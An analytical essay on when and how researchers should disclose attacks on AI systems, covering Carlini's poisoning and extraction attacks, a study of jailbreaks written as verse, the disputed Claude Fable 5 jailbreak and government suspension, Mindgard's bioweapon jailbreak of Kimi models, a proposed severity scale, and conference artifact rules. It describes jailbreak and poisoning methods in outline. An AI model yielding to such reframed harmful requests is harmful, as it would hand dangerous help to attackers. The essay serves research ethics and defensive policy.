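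Carlini also distinguishes a single flaw from a new class of flaws. In the early 2010s he found about a hundred ordinary website flaws and reported them to the developers, sometimes for a bounty. He rarely made them public because others had nothing to learn from them. For his first research paper, he and his future doctoral adviser found that over half of the browser extensions they studied were vulnerable. They gave the developers time to fix the flaws, then published so that other developers would not repeat the mistakes.

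One of his cases fits the rule badly. As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found a flaw in the university's enrollment system that would have let him change other students' enrollment. It was easy to patch in principle, but everyone who had built the system had left and nobody could repair it. Carlini kept quiet for four years, although a flaw that nobody will patch would seem to call for quick publication. He reasoned that publishing would not have reduced the harm, because students could not stop using the system and no other university was likely to adopt it.

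Carlini's case for publishing quickly is strong when nobody can fix the weakness in time, but the people at risk can protect themselves once they know about it.

### From dataset poisoning to Glaze

When Carlini began attacking machine learning models in 2018, few people used them, so he warned only the researchers whose models he had broken. He became more careful as more people began using them.

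| Target | What the attack achieved | What Carlini and his coauthors did |
|---|---|---|
| Image datasets | Showed that an outsider could plant harmful images in training data for under $100 | Warned the datasets' owners, who added a safeguard before publication |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT model | Copied part of the model for a few hundred dollars | Told OpenAI, which made a fix before publication |
| ChatGPT | Recovered some of the data that OpenAI had trained it on | Gave OpenAI 90 days to make a fix, then published |
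| Glaze | Removed the protection from artists' images | Sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but did not wait for a fix |

The first attack is a form of dataset poisoning, which means planting material in data that other people will use to train models. The owners could stop this version, but nobody could stop poisoning in general, so Carlini thought people needed to know about the risk early. He normally publishes attacks that recover training data as soon as he finds them, because waiting would help nobody and someone might train another model on sensitive data in the meantime. He made an exception for ChatGPT because OpenAI could change the service.

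Carlini compares Glaze to the encryption standard AES. Glaze makes small changes to a picture that should make it useless for training a model. Someone who wants to train on the picture can save it and use it once an attack on Glaze appears. A better version of Glaze would protect only later pictures, because neither the artist nor Zhao's group can update copies that others have already downloaded.

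The argument depends on whether other people would find the attack anyway. Suppose artists have already posted 100,000 protected pictures and post another 1,000 a day. If others will soon find the attack, the first 100,000 will be exposed whatever Carlini does, and waiting 90 days adds 90,000 more. If nobody else would find it for years, publishing exposes 100,000 pictures that would have stayed safe for that time. Carlini describes the attack as quite simple, which supports the first assumption. He could also have warned artists that Glaze was broken and held back the details for a while, an option his post does not discuss. But artists would then have had to take his word over the toolmakers'.

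Carlini replies to Zhao that a person can enjoy breaking systems and still try to limit the harm this causes, and that nobody can fix a system without knowing it is broken. The reply is reasonable, because Carlini's reasons for working on Glaze don't determine whether the decision about it was right. But neither man was neutral, since Carlini had broken several of the Zhao group's defenses and his rule supports the decision Zhao had criticized him for.

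### Another team, one week later

When researchers wait for a developer's fix before publishing, a slow fix can let another team publish first and get the credit. Carlini mentions that another team discovered the model-stealing attack independently and published it a week after he and his coauthors did. If OpenAI had needed two more weeks, Carlini's team would have had to choose between coming second and publishing before the attack was fixed.

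The longer a researcher waits, the more likely it is that someone else will publish the same result first. If the chance of that is 10% in any month, it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over a 90-day wait. The 10% is invented, but the one-week gap suggests that the real figure can be high for a popular target. Carlini already had a long publication record, so coming second would have hurt him much less than it would hurt a student applying to doctoral programs with a single result.

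Carlini argues for publishing on the grounds that someone else was bound to find the attack and might have exploited it quietly. This is a good reason not to keep a weakness secret forever, but a weaker reason to publish before a fix is ready, because publication gives the method to everyone at once, while a rediscovery may give it to only one more team. The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants credit, since a researcher can nearly always claim that a rival is close, although in this case there was one.

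### Jailbreaks written as verse

Carlini's AI cases were about when to publish. An Italian-led team published its results at once but left out the jailbreaks it had used. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that chatbots often answered harmful requests written as verse. Its ten authors include researchers from Icaro Lab, a collaboration between Sapienza University in Rome and a think tank called DexAI, according to Wired's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025).

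The team wrote 20 poems by hand and tried each one once on 25 models from nine providers. On average, 62% of the responses were unsafe. The rate ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 62% may include responses that went along with a harmful request without giving usable instructions, because the judges could count those as unsafe. The results for the 20 poems include no score for the same requests in prose, so they do not show how much the verse contributed. For that comparison, the team had a model turn 1,200 requests from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. The share of unsafe responses rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse.

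Reporters covered the study within days. On November 20, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* that the weaknesses might breach the European Union's AI Act. Wired's headline about a nuclear weapon greatly overstated the evidence. Getting an unsafe response from a model is far less than building a weapon, and the two requests that Bisconti and colleagues classed as nuclear had success rates of 56% and 40%, both below the average.

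The study was still drawing interest in May 2026, when a New York Times story featured it near the top. The Star in Malaysia ran the story as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). The story gave the number of systems as 31, compared with 25 in the November paper.

### Withholding the poems

Bisconti and colleagues left the poems out "to maintain safety" and printed a harmless one about baking a cake instead. They told Wired that the verse was "too dangerous to share with the public", according to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*. Futurism had already covered the study, and a month later it published an article by Landymore about the secrecy, *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*.

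Landymore also quotes Matteo Prandi, one of the authors, as calling the poems something "that almost everybody can do". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are too dangerous to release. If almost anybody can write such a poem after reading the paper's title, releasing 20 more would add little danger. The finding would be less alarming than it sounds if the poems took skill to write, but they cannot have taken much. Federico Pierucci, another author, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that no specialist had written them and that the team might have been "terrible poets". Ready-made poems might still save an attacker some work, since the handwritten ones succeeded more often than the converted ones, although the two sets contained different requests.

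The poetry study got attention despite withholding the poems. The blog post *Mad drunk on the mead of poetry* (2025) describes the paper spreading quickly among the blogger's acquaintances even though it had no examples of the attacks. At least for press coverage, the study is a clear counterexample to the idea that releasing more detail always earns more credit, and Landymore's headline suggests that secrecy can even help. Detail may matter more for citations, because other researchers need something to run.

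The security specialist Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision to withhold the poems. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (2025), he wrote, "They should release their data." He later added a link to a rebuttal of the paper. A reader commenting on the post relayed a harsher complaint from the AI critic David Gerard, who called the paper "an advert" and considered this kind of work marketing. The reader pointed out that most of the authors have ties to DexAI, which sells services related to ethical AI. Seven of the ten list it as an affiliation. This gives them a commercial reason to want attention, but it does not make the results wrong.

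The lack of data matters more. Bisconti and colleagues chose judge models that anyone can download so that others could repeat and audit the evaluation, but outsiders can't do either without the poems. Readers also can't check whether each poem asks for the same thing as a plain request would. The larger test has the same problem, because the model that converted the 1,200 requests used five of the withheld poems as examples of style.

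Readers can still check the published figures against each other, and some do not agree. In the abstract, Bisconti and colleagues write that verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, but in the introduction they put the increase at up to three times. The results show an average increase of about five times, and only Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reached 18. They also call the jailbreak universal, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe responses to requests converted to verse than to the originals. The paper was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, and a reviewer could have caught these problems without seeing the poems.

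Carlini's rule gives no clear answer here. The converted poems worked only 5% of the time on Anthropic's models and 9% on OpenAI's, which suggests that developers can reduce the weakness considerably. But Pierucci told DW that people could reword a harmful request in countless ways, and several of the models are open-weight and therefore hard to patch.

His second consideration favors some secrecy. Artists who learn that Glaze is broken can stop relying on it, but the possible victims of a chemical weapon or a computer attack cannot protect themselves by avoiding a chatbot that somebody else uses. Publication can help them only through developers, regulators and companies that build on these models. The general finding was enough to alert those groups, and the team said it had contacted developers to share its results. Publishing the idea and withholding the poems was therefore defensible,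 though the team could have met much of Schneier's objection by sharing the poems with other researchers on request, as the Illinois group had offered to do with its prompts.

### ADVERSA's disclosure statement

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, also withheld prompts in *ADVERSA*, a study of chatbots' safeguards over long conversations. According to its disclosure statement, the exact wording of successful prompts could help people misuse the models and would add little to research. Other researchers can request the prompts. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the developers, reasoning that the jailbreaks relied on widely known approaches and the study had found no new technical weakness.

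Each reason is sensible, but they are hard to reconcile. If the wording would help attackers enough to justify keeping it private, it should also help the developers who have to block it. Sending it to them would have taken little time, though an outsider may have trouble finding the right person. Carlini, for example, had spent months looking for someone in the Malaysian government who would take a report about its immigration system.

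Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts but released the code and scoring records, and lists the model that wrote the prompts among the released tools. Withholding the prompts therefore provides limited protection, since a capable user could generate others. Owiredu-Ashley also gave up little credit by withholding them, because the paper presents the tools as its main contribution.

### The unilateralist's curse

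These researchers decided what to do with one finding at a time, but other people may have the same finding and decide differently. A jailbreak that its finder withheld in July 2026, for example, stays private only as long as everyone else who finds it withholds it too.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes this kind of situation, in which several people can each take a step that would affect all the others, and each wants only what is best for everyone. If each acts on personal judgment alone, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

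Ten students might find an input that makes the homework assistant give away final answers. Nine decide that posting it would do more harm than good, but the tenth thinks it would be harmless and posts it, and soon the whole school has it. The student with the lowest estimate of the harm has effectively made the decision for all ten, and is also the one most likely to have underestimated it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the bidder who values the item most wins and may therefore have paid too much.

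The chance of publication is easy to calculate in a simple case. If n people find the same weakness and each publishes with probability p,

chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten people find an attack and each has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring that back down to 10%, each finder would have to publish only about 1% of the time. If Prandi is right that almost everybody can write the poems, even that much restraint would not be enough, because with 300 finders who each publish 1% of the time, the chance that at least one publishes is 95%.

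The formula assumes that the finders decide independently, but real researchers often do not. They talk to each other, read the same guidelines and answer to the same conferences. Suppose ten finders all consider half of all findings too dangerous to publish, and each independently publishes the other half 20% of the time. Each finder still publishes 10% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of them publishes falls from 65% to about 45%. If all ten always made the same decision, that chance would be 10%.

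Competition has the opposite effect, because a researcher who hears that a rival has the same result may publish sooner to keep priority. If that raised each finder's chance of publishing from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of the ten does would rise to 89%. So contact between finders helps if they agree on a common plan but hurts if it starts a race.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Effective Altruism Concepts' *unilateralists curse* lists ways to do this, including talking to the others first, making a group decision or deferring to their views. A jailbreak finder would have trouble doing any of these, because the other finders are usually unknown. The developer is the obvious party to consult, but it has a commercial interest in silence. If Carlini had needed Zhao's group to agree, artists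 might have kept relying on Glaze.

A more basic objection is that unilateral action often turns out well. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues this and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The formula gives only the chance of publication, and a high chance is welcome if publication would do more good than harm. The curse is most worrying when mistakes are severe and permanent. Publishing a working method for causing serious harm is much more likely to be such a mistake than publishing a warning that a defense does not work.

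The theory also implies a limit to what better incentives could achieve. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, too many people act even though nobody wants credit. Removing every reward for early publication would make each finder less likely to publish, but one could still misjudge the harm and publish.

### Credit, principle or both

The best evidence about motives comes from cases where credit and principle conflicted. Carlini waited for the owners to act before publishing the poisoning, model-stealing and ChatGPT attacks, at some risk that someone else would publish first. A researcher who cared only about credit would have published immediately. But Carlini may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, and he still got his papers, two of them at leading conferences. His silence about the Berkeley flaw is stronger evidence of principle, because it earned him nothing. However,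 he chose these examples himself to answer an accusation, so they may not be typical of his decisions.

The Glaze attack is weak evidence of Carlini's motives because his rule and his interest in credit both favored immediate publication. The poetry team's motives are also hard to tell apart. Withholding the poems somewhat reduced the risk of misuse and gave reporters a better story, while quick publication of the paper secured credit for being first. Owiredu-Ashley's decision to withhold prompts may well have been principled, but it required little sacrifice.

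Delaying publication is a harder test of a researcher's concern about harm than withholding examples, because a researcher who withholds examples can still publish first. Carlini could wait 90 days without giving up much. A student who waited that long might have to submit an application without their only result, so a student who publishes early may care about the harm just as much as he does.

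## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: public jailbreak claims and a private report

Carlini and the poetry team had to consider what attackers might do with their findings, but a jailbreak finding can also lead a government to restrict a model. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model that Anthropic had released three days earlier, after learning of a possible jailbreak. An anonymous hacker had publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, but the finding that reached the government came from a private report by researchers at Amazon.

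### The launch and the public claim

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

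Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that the post did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

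Screenshots could not settle the dispute, because a screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation may show answers from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that responds instead when a request touches on a dangerous subject. Opus 4.8 could have written some of the answers Pliny received. But only Anthropic could check its records, so outsiders had to trust the company about which model had written what.

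The two sides also seem to have meant different things by "jailbreak". Under the usual definition, a pupil who talks a homework assistant into reciting a multiplication table it had refused to recite has jailbroken it, even though the table is in every textbook. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give real help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By June 30 the company was using the word more broadly, to mean techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it described those reported so far for Fable 5 as minor.

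Pliny's claim could attract attention whether or not it was right. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stated as fact that somebody had bypassed the model's restrictions on cyberattacks. A commenter on the post credited Pliny and compared the hacker to the Greek philosopher Diogenes.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government export control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that tested his access to Fable 5 every minute, and he lost access at 9:59 that evening.

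The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and on June 30 it said the report came from Amazon. It did not explain in either statement how the report reached the government or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first. Telling Anthropic first would have followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure and given the company a chance to fix the weakness before the government acted.

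The evidence linking the report to the order also comes largely from Anthropic. Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of the report, so the report probably led to the order. But without a published explanation from the government, outsiders cannot rule out that Pliny's claim added to the concern.

Relations between the company and officials may also have mattered. An Axios article that Willison quotes described personality clashes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that officials no longer felt dismissed. Carlini was reportedly among those who went to Washington to meet the Commerce Department about the order.

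### How serious the finding was

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers used their method to make Fable 5 identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that all eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. Its June 12 statement had mentioned only minor, already known flaws and no exploit code, so the finding looked somewhat more serious in the later account.

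Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said Anthropic was not paying her. Willison quotes her explaining that the researchers used published code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She considered Fable 5's behavior ordinary defensive work, "the model working as intended", and argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

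Anthropic's fix partly supports her argument. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding and debugging.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little new help. It is weaker evidence about the method, which might also work on tasks that weaker models can't do. Testing this would mean trying the Amazon method on tasks that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but its posts do not describe such a test. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

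Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the finding minor. Moussouris's opinion carries more weight because she had less to gain, though she received the report from Anthropic.

The government's response also looks out of proportion beside a case from July. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol became publicly available as the government lifted its limits on access. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in it within hours. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior, while the Amazon method, according to Anthropic, unblocked very little. If UK AISI and Anthropic are both right, the government responded more harshly to the narrower jailbreak, though the newsletter describes the two cases as the same pattern. Anthropic had objected in June that suspending models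 over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

### Publicity and influence

Pliny's public claim got immediate coverage, which credited a name people already associated with jailbreaks. Pliny didn't need a peer-reviewed paper or agreement that the method worked to get that coverage. Anthropic's denial probably helped spread the claim, since SecurityWeek's story was about the dispute.

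The Amazon researchers had far more influence but received much less personal credit. Anthropic names their employer but none of them. Much of the attention went to the suspension, which Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* said had the "tech world scrambling". The lack of personal credit may not matter much to employees of a large company, because their managers know what they did and pay them anyway. A student with the same finding could hardly put it on an application without publishing something.

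An independent researcher would probably also have had more trouble getting officials to listen. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and later joined the work on grading jailbreaks, so it had business reasons to care about the model's safety and the standing to raise concerns. The report therefore shows that private disclosure can have a large effect, but not that it would work as well for someone without an employer like Amazon.

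### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and so no shared standard for when to act. It proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and outlined the criteria when it announced Fable 5's return. A fuller draft followed within days, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered it on July 4.

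The draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each one on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak gives expert-level help or makes experts much faster |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
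| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential | It is already public or very easy to find |

Raters add the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below it. Raters may raise the level if the total understates the danger, for example when the developer cannot fix the weakness soon, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores would have been.

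Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find the flaw before any other tool could. Today the same output would score zero, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

The same reasoning would put the Amazon finding at level 0, if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right. Pliny's June screenshots would also be level 0 if they contained only public information. Pliny's release of the model's supposed internal instructions would not count, because Anthropic excludes such leaks and publishes instructions of this kind itself.

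The finding that took Anthropic's model offline gets the lowest rating on Anthropic's own scale, which is convenient for the company. The principle is still sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should not alarm anyone. But a low rating becomes less reassuring as more models become capable of dangerous tasks. If three companies release models that can all do the same dangerous task once jailbroken, each jailbreak adds little to what attackers can get from the other two models. Each could therefore receive a low rating even though the three together are a serious problem.

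If the severity scale were used to credit researchers, its discoverability score would reward full disclosure. Suppose two researchers find the same jailbreak, and one reports it in confidence while the other posts it online. The confidential report gets zero for discoverability and the post gets the maximum, so the researcher who posted it may end up with the more severe rating. This is right for a developer deciding what to fix first, because a public method needs faster attention. But employers, conferences or bounty programs that want to use the scale for credit should leave this score out.

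Researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a program on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws, and can email comments on the scale. Anthropic has said it is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that AI should have the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago. The HackerOne program is narrower than that, so a researcher with a jailbreak that concerns biology, or one that works on another company's model, would have to report it elsewhere.

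Anthropic's version is an early draft. The same four criteria now appear in the Frontier Model Forum's draft, which is still open for comment, so the industry has not yet agreed on a standard. A standard also would not bind governments, which could still suspend a model over a jailbreak rated trivial on the scale.

### Pliny's decision to withhold

On July 24, Pliny claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but did not release it, citing fear of "more model bans". Six weeks earlier, Pliny had quickly posted screenshots. If the stated reason is true, the suspension changed what at least one well-known jailbreaker was willing to publish.

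This is a single case, and the only evidence for it is Pliny's own account. Nobody independent had verified the technique, and a person with no working jailbreak could have written the same post. Announcing a jailbreak without releasing it takes little effort and can still bring attention and a claim to priority. Withholding the jailbreak also protects the claim from the kind of rebuttal Anthropic gave in June, when it could examine the outputs.

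The claim could still be true, though. In July, FAR.AI found no jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that met its standard, but it tried only publicly documented techniques. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the same model, so skilled people can evidently find jailbreaks that a search of known methods misses.

Pliny's reason was concern about bans on the models, whereas Carlini and the poetry team worried about people an attacker might hurt. Someone who mainly fears misuse should want the developer to know about the weakness and fix it, but someone who mainly fears a ban has a reason to tell nobody, because the Fable 5 suspension followed a private report.

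Anthropic has since promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks. This should give officials better information than they had in June, and a confirmed report with a severity rating may be less likely to cause an overreaction than an unexplained warning. But it also means that if a researcher reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic, the government will probably hear of it. If others share Pliny's fear, the suspension may have discouraged private reports as well as public ones, which would leave weaknesses open to anyone else who finds them.

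### Mindgard and Moonshot

Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, had trouble getting a developer to react at all. Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reported for the BBC on September 29 that Mindgard had jailbroken Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The models then discussed how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations.

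According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a summary of the BBC's reporting, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and again a week later, then published a blog post on September 12. Mindgard says that Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Moonshot also began an internal review.

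Mindgard waited 47 days after its first email before publishing, about half as long as Carlini and his coauthors gave OpenAI to fix ChatGPT. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, defended publication by saying the firm had told the developer first and was withholding key details of the method. Waiting longer would have helped only if Moonshot was working on a fix, and the company had given no sign of that.

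Even a fix might not have reached every user. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 by July 27, the day of Mindgard's first email. Moonshot could then fix its own service but not the copies other people were running.

The headlines overstated the finding. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Mindgard did not establish whether the models' advice would work. Moonshot replied that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests, but this does not rule out jailbreaks, since a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken.

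Mindgard, which sells security testing, also had a commercial interest in the coverage, because it benefits when people hear that AI systems are insecure and that it found the problem. Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026) appeared the day after the BBC's story, which outlets in Bangladesh, Romania and India also retold. Few such companies could buy as much advertising. ESET had benefited in the same way from announcing PromptLock. This interest encourages firms to choose dramatic subjects such as biological weapons over duller ones, and gives them little reason to spend money checking whether the advice works, though it does not make Mindgard's finding false.

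Security firms, however, do not necessarily need full disclosure for marketing. Mindgard got its coverage without publishing the key details, and a firm that sells its skill at breaking models may prefer to keep its methods from competitors. An academic who wants citations has more reason to release something that others can run.

Publicity may also have prompted Moonshot to respond when private warnings had not. By Mindgard's account, Moonshot did not answer two emails and apparently did not respond to the blog post either, but it did respond once a major broadcaster got involved. A researcher who learns from this will take the next finding to a reporter sooner, though a student with a routine finding is much less likely to get coverage than a company with a dramatic one.

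## Publication rules that reward release and publication rules that reward restraint

A student whose finding would not interest a reporter can still earn credit by publishing a conference paper, and conferences set conditions on what authors release. A jailbreak paper has to satisfy both open-science rules, which require authors to share whatever others need to check a result, and ethics rules, which require them to protect anyone the result could hurt.

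### What USENIX Security requires

In its preliminary call for papers for August 2027, USENIX requires every submission to include an open science appendix. Authors must list the artifacts others need to evaluate the paper's main contributions and explain how to get them or why they cannot provide them. Examples of reasons to keep artifacts from the public are licensing restrictions, adversarial risk (the chance that someone will use the material to attack a system) and harm to people in the study. If an artifact can be public, the conference accepts the paper only on condition that the authors release it, and a committee checks the final link.

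The 2027 USENIX rules fix a problem in the 2026 rules, which made acceptance conditional on the continued public availability of any artifacts provided at submission. Taken literally, this meant that researchers who showed dangerous prompts to reviewers had also agreed to publish them, so it was safer to withhold them. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to give reviewers even sensitive artifacts if possible and to say which ones will stay private. Reviewers must keep them confidential.

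The 2027 rules also have a broader exemption for dangerous material. The 2026 rules allowed authors to hold back attack methods only until defenses were in place, while the 2027 rules set no such limit. In a separate 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX said authors might withhold exploits for unknown flaws but expected them to share everything else. It warned that it would reject even conditionally accepted papers if their authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason.

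USENIX has loosened its ethics rules. For 2026, it required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to a page. Authors had to identify the people and companies their work could affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. In its guidelines, USENIX told authors not to pick a decision first and look for arguments afterward. It also said that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish, but a conference cannot credit researchers for a paper they never submit. For 2027, USENIX only recommends the appendix. Reviewers still assess each paper's ethics, and the chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

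USENIX has also become less clear about when authors must report weaknesses to developers. Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers were expected to report a weakness as soon as they discovered it. The conference could reject a paper if its authors had not done so before submitting and had no convincing ethical argument for waiting. The 2027 call sets no deadline. It refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for examples and advice, so reviewers may or may not enforce the old expectation.

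An author in 2027 must therefore explain why any code is missing but need not discuss harm. Releasing everything requires less written justification than withholding the dangerous part.

### A jailbreak paper under these rules

Suppose a doctoral student finds a new kind of wording that gets a commercial chatbot and an open-weight model to answer harmful requests. She has 200 working prompts, a program that writes more of them, the models' responses and a program that scores the responses. USENIX lists jailbreaks among relevant attacks, so she can submit a paper if she shows why the attack matters for the security of computer systems.

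| Material | For reviewers | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring program | She submits it | She must release it, because it is harmless |
| The 200 prompts | She submits them if possible | She may cite adversarial risk and withhold them |
| Program that writes prompts | She submits it if possible | She may withhold it, although readers need it to test her main claim |
| Harmful responses | She submits them if possible | She may withhold them and release only the scores |

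USENIX asks researchers who submit papers on attacks to describe who might carry out the attack, which parts of a system it exposes, how general it is and how practical it is. A jailbreak that works on many models with little effort does well on generality and practicality, but it is also the most dangerous kind to release. Researchers with stronger papers therefore have better reason to withhold the evidence that readers would use to check their work.

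The call leaves open who decides whether an artifact can be public. The committee can check a link in a minute, but it has to use judgment to decide whether releasing the prompts would cause harm. A student who expects skeptical reviewers may release the prompts to avoid an argument that could get her paper rejected.

Submitting the prompts confidentially also carries a risk. USENIX asks for artifacts to be shared through anonymous links without any tracking, so that authors and reviewers stay anonymous to each other. This makes sense for ordinary code, but it means the student cannot record who has opened her file of working jailbreaks, whereas a system designed for restricted access would keep that record.

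She should also tell both developers, although only the chatbot's developer can fix the weakness for every user. The 2026 guidelines suggest contacting a coordinating body, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, when a weakness is widespread or many organizations have to act.

The USENIX schedule leaves plenty of time for a fix, so she loses nothing with the conference by waiting 90 days. If she had submitted the paper on August 25, 2026, and told the company the same day, the 90 days would have ended on November 23, ten days before USENIX announces its decisions. USENIX publishes papers from that round after January 14, 2027, and authors can ask it to hold them until the conference opens on August 11, almost a year after submission.

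Preprints create the pressure to hurry. USENIX allows them during review, and authors may also disclose a weakness publicly in that period. If a rival has a 10% chance of publishing the same result in any month (the invented rate from the discussion of Carlini's attacks), the rival's chance of publishing first is about 39% by January 14 and 71% by August 11. Rejection makes waiting even riskier, because USENIX does not let authors resubmit a first-round paper to the second round of the same year. A student who follows the rules but posts nothing therefore risks losing both priority and the publication.

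### How other conferences differ

Three leading conferences put the same obligations together differently.

| | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE S&P 2027 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Required, unless authors justify withholding them | Strongly encouraged | Enough information to reproduce the results, which can include descriptions of code |
| Telling the developer | No stated deadline | By the rebuttal deadline at the latest | According to the system owner's procedures |
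| Ethics | Appendix encouraged | Statement required, with an ethics committee for difficult cases | Code of ethics and a required checklist |
| Preprints | Allowed | Allowed, but without wide advertising | Allowed |

IEEE S&P has the clearest disclosure deadline. It strongly recommends that authors tell developers before submitting, and requires them to do so by the time they answer the reviewers' questions. The chairs consider longer delays only in exceptional cases. Artifacts are optional, so the student could withhold her prompts without proving that they are dangerous. For an attack paper, these rules protect users better than the USENIX rules do, but they give readers less to check.

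NeurIPS (2026) gives developers more control. In its code of ethics, it directs authors who expose a security weakness to follow the system owner's responsible disclosure procedures. This works if the owner has sensible procedures and responds to reports. Mindgard says Moonshot did not reply to two reports, and a researcher in that position would not know when the procedure had ended. NeurIPS also recommends controlled access to models with a high risk of misuse, which would be a natural basis for controlling access to dangerous prompts too.

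ACM CCS, another leading security conference, gives authors a 2026 template with sections on open science and ethics, and refers them to USENIX's 2026 ethics policy for details.

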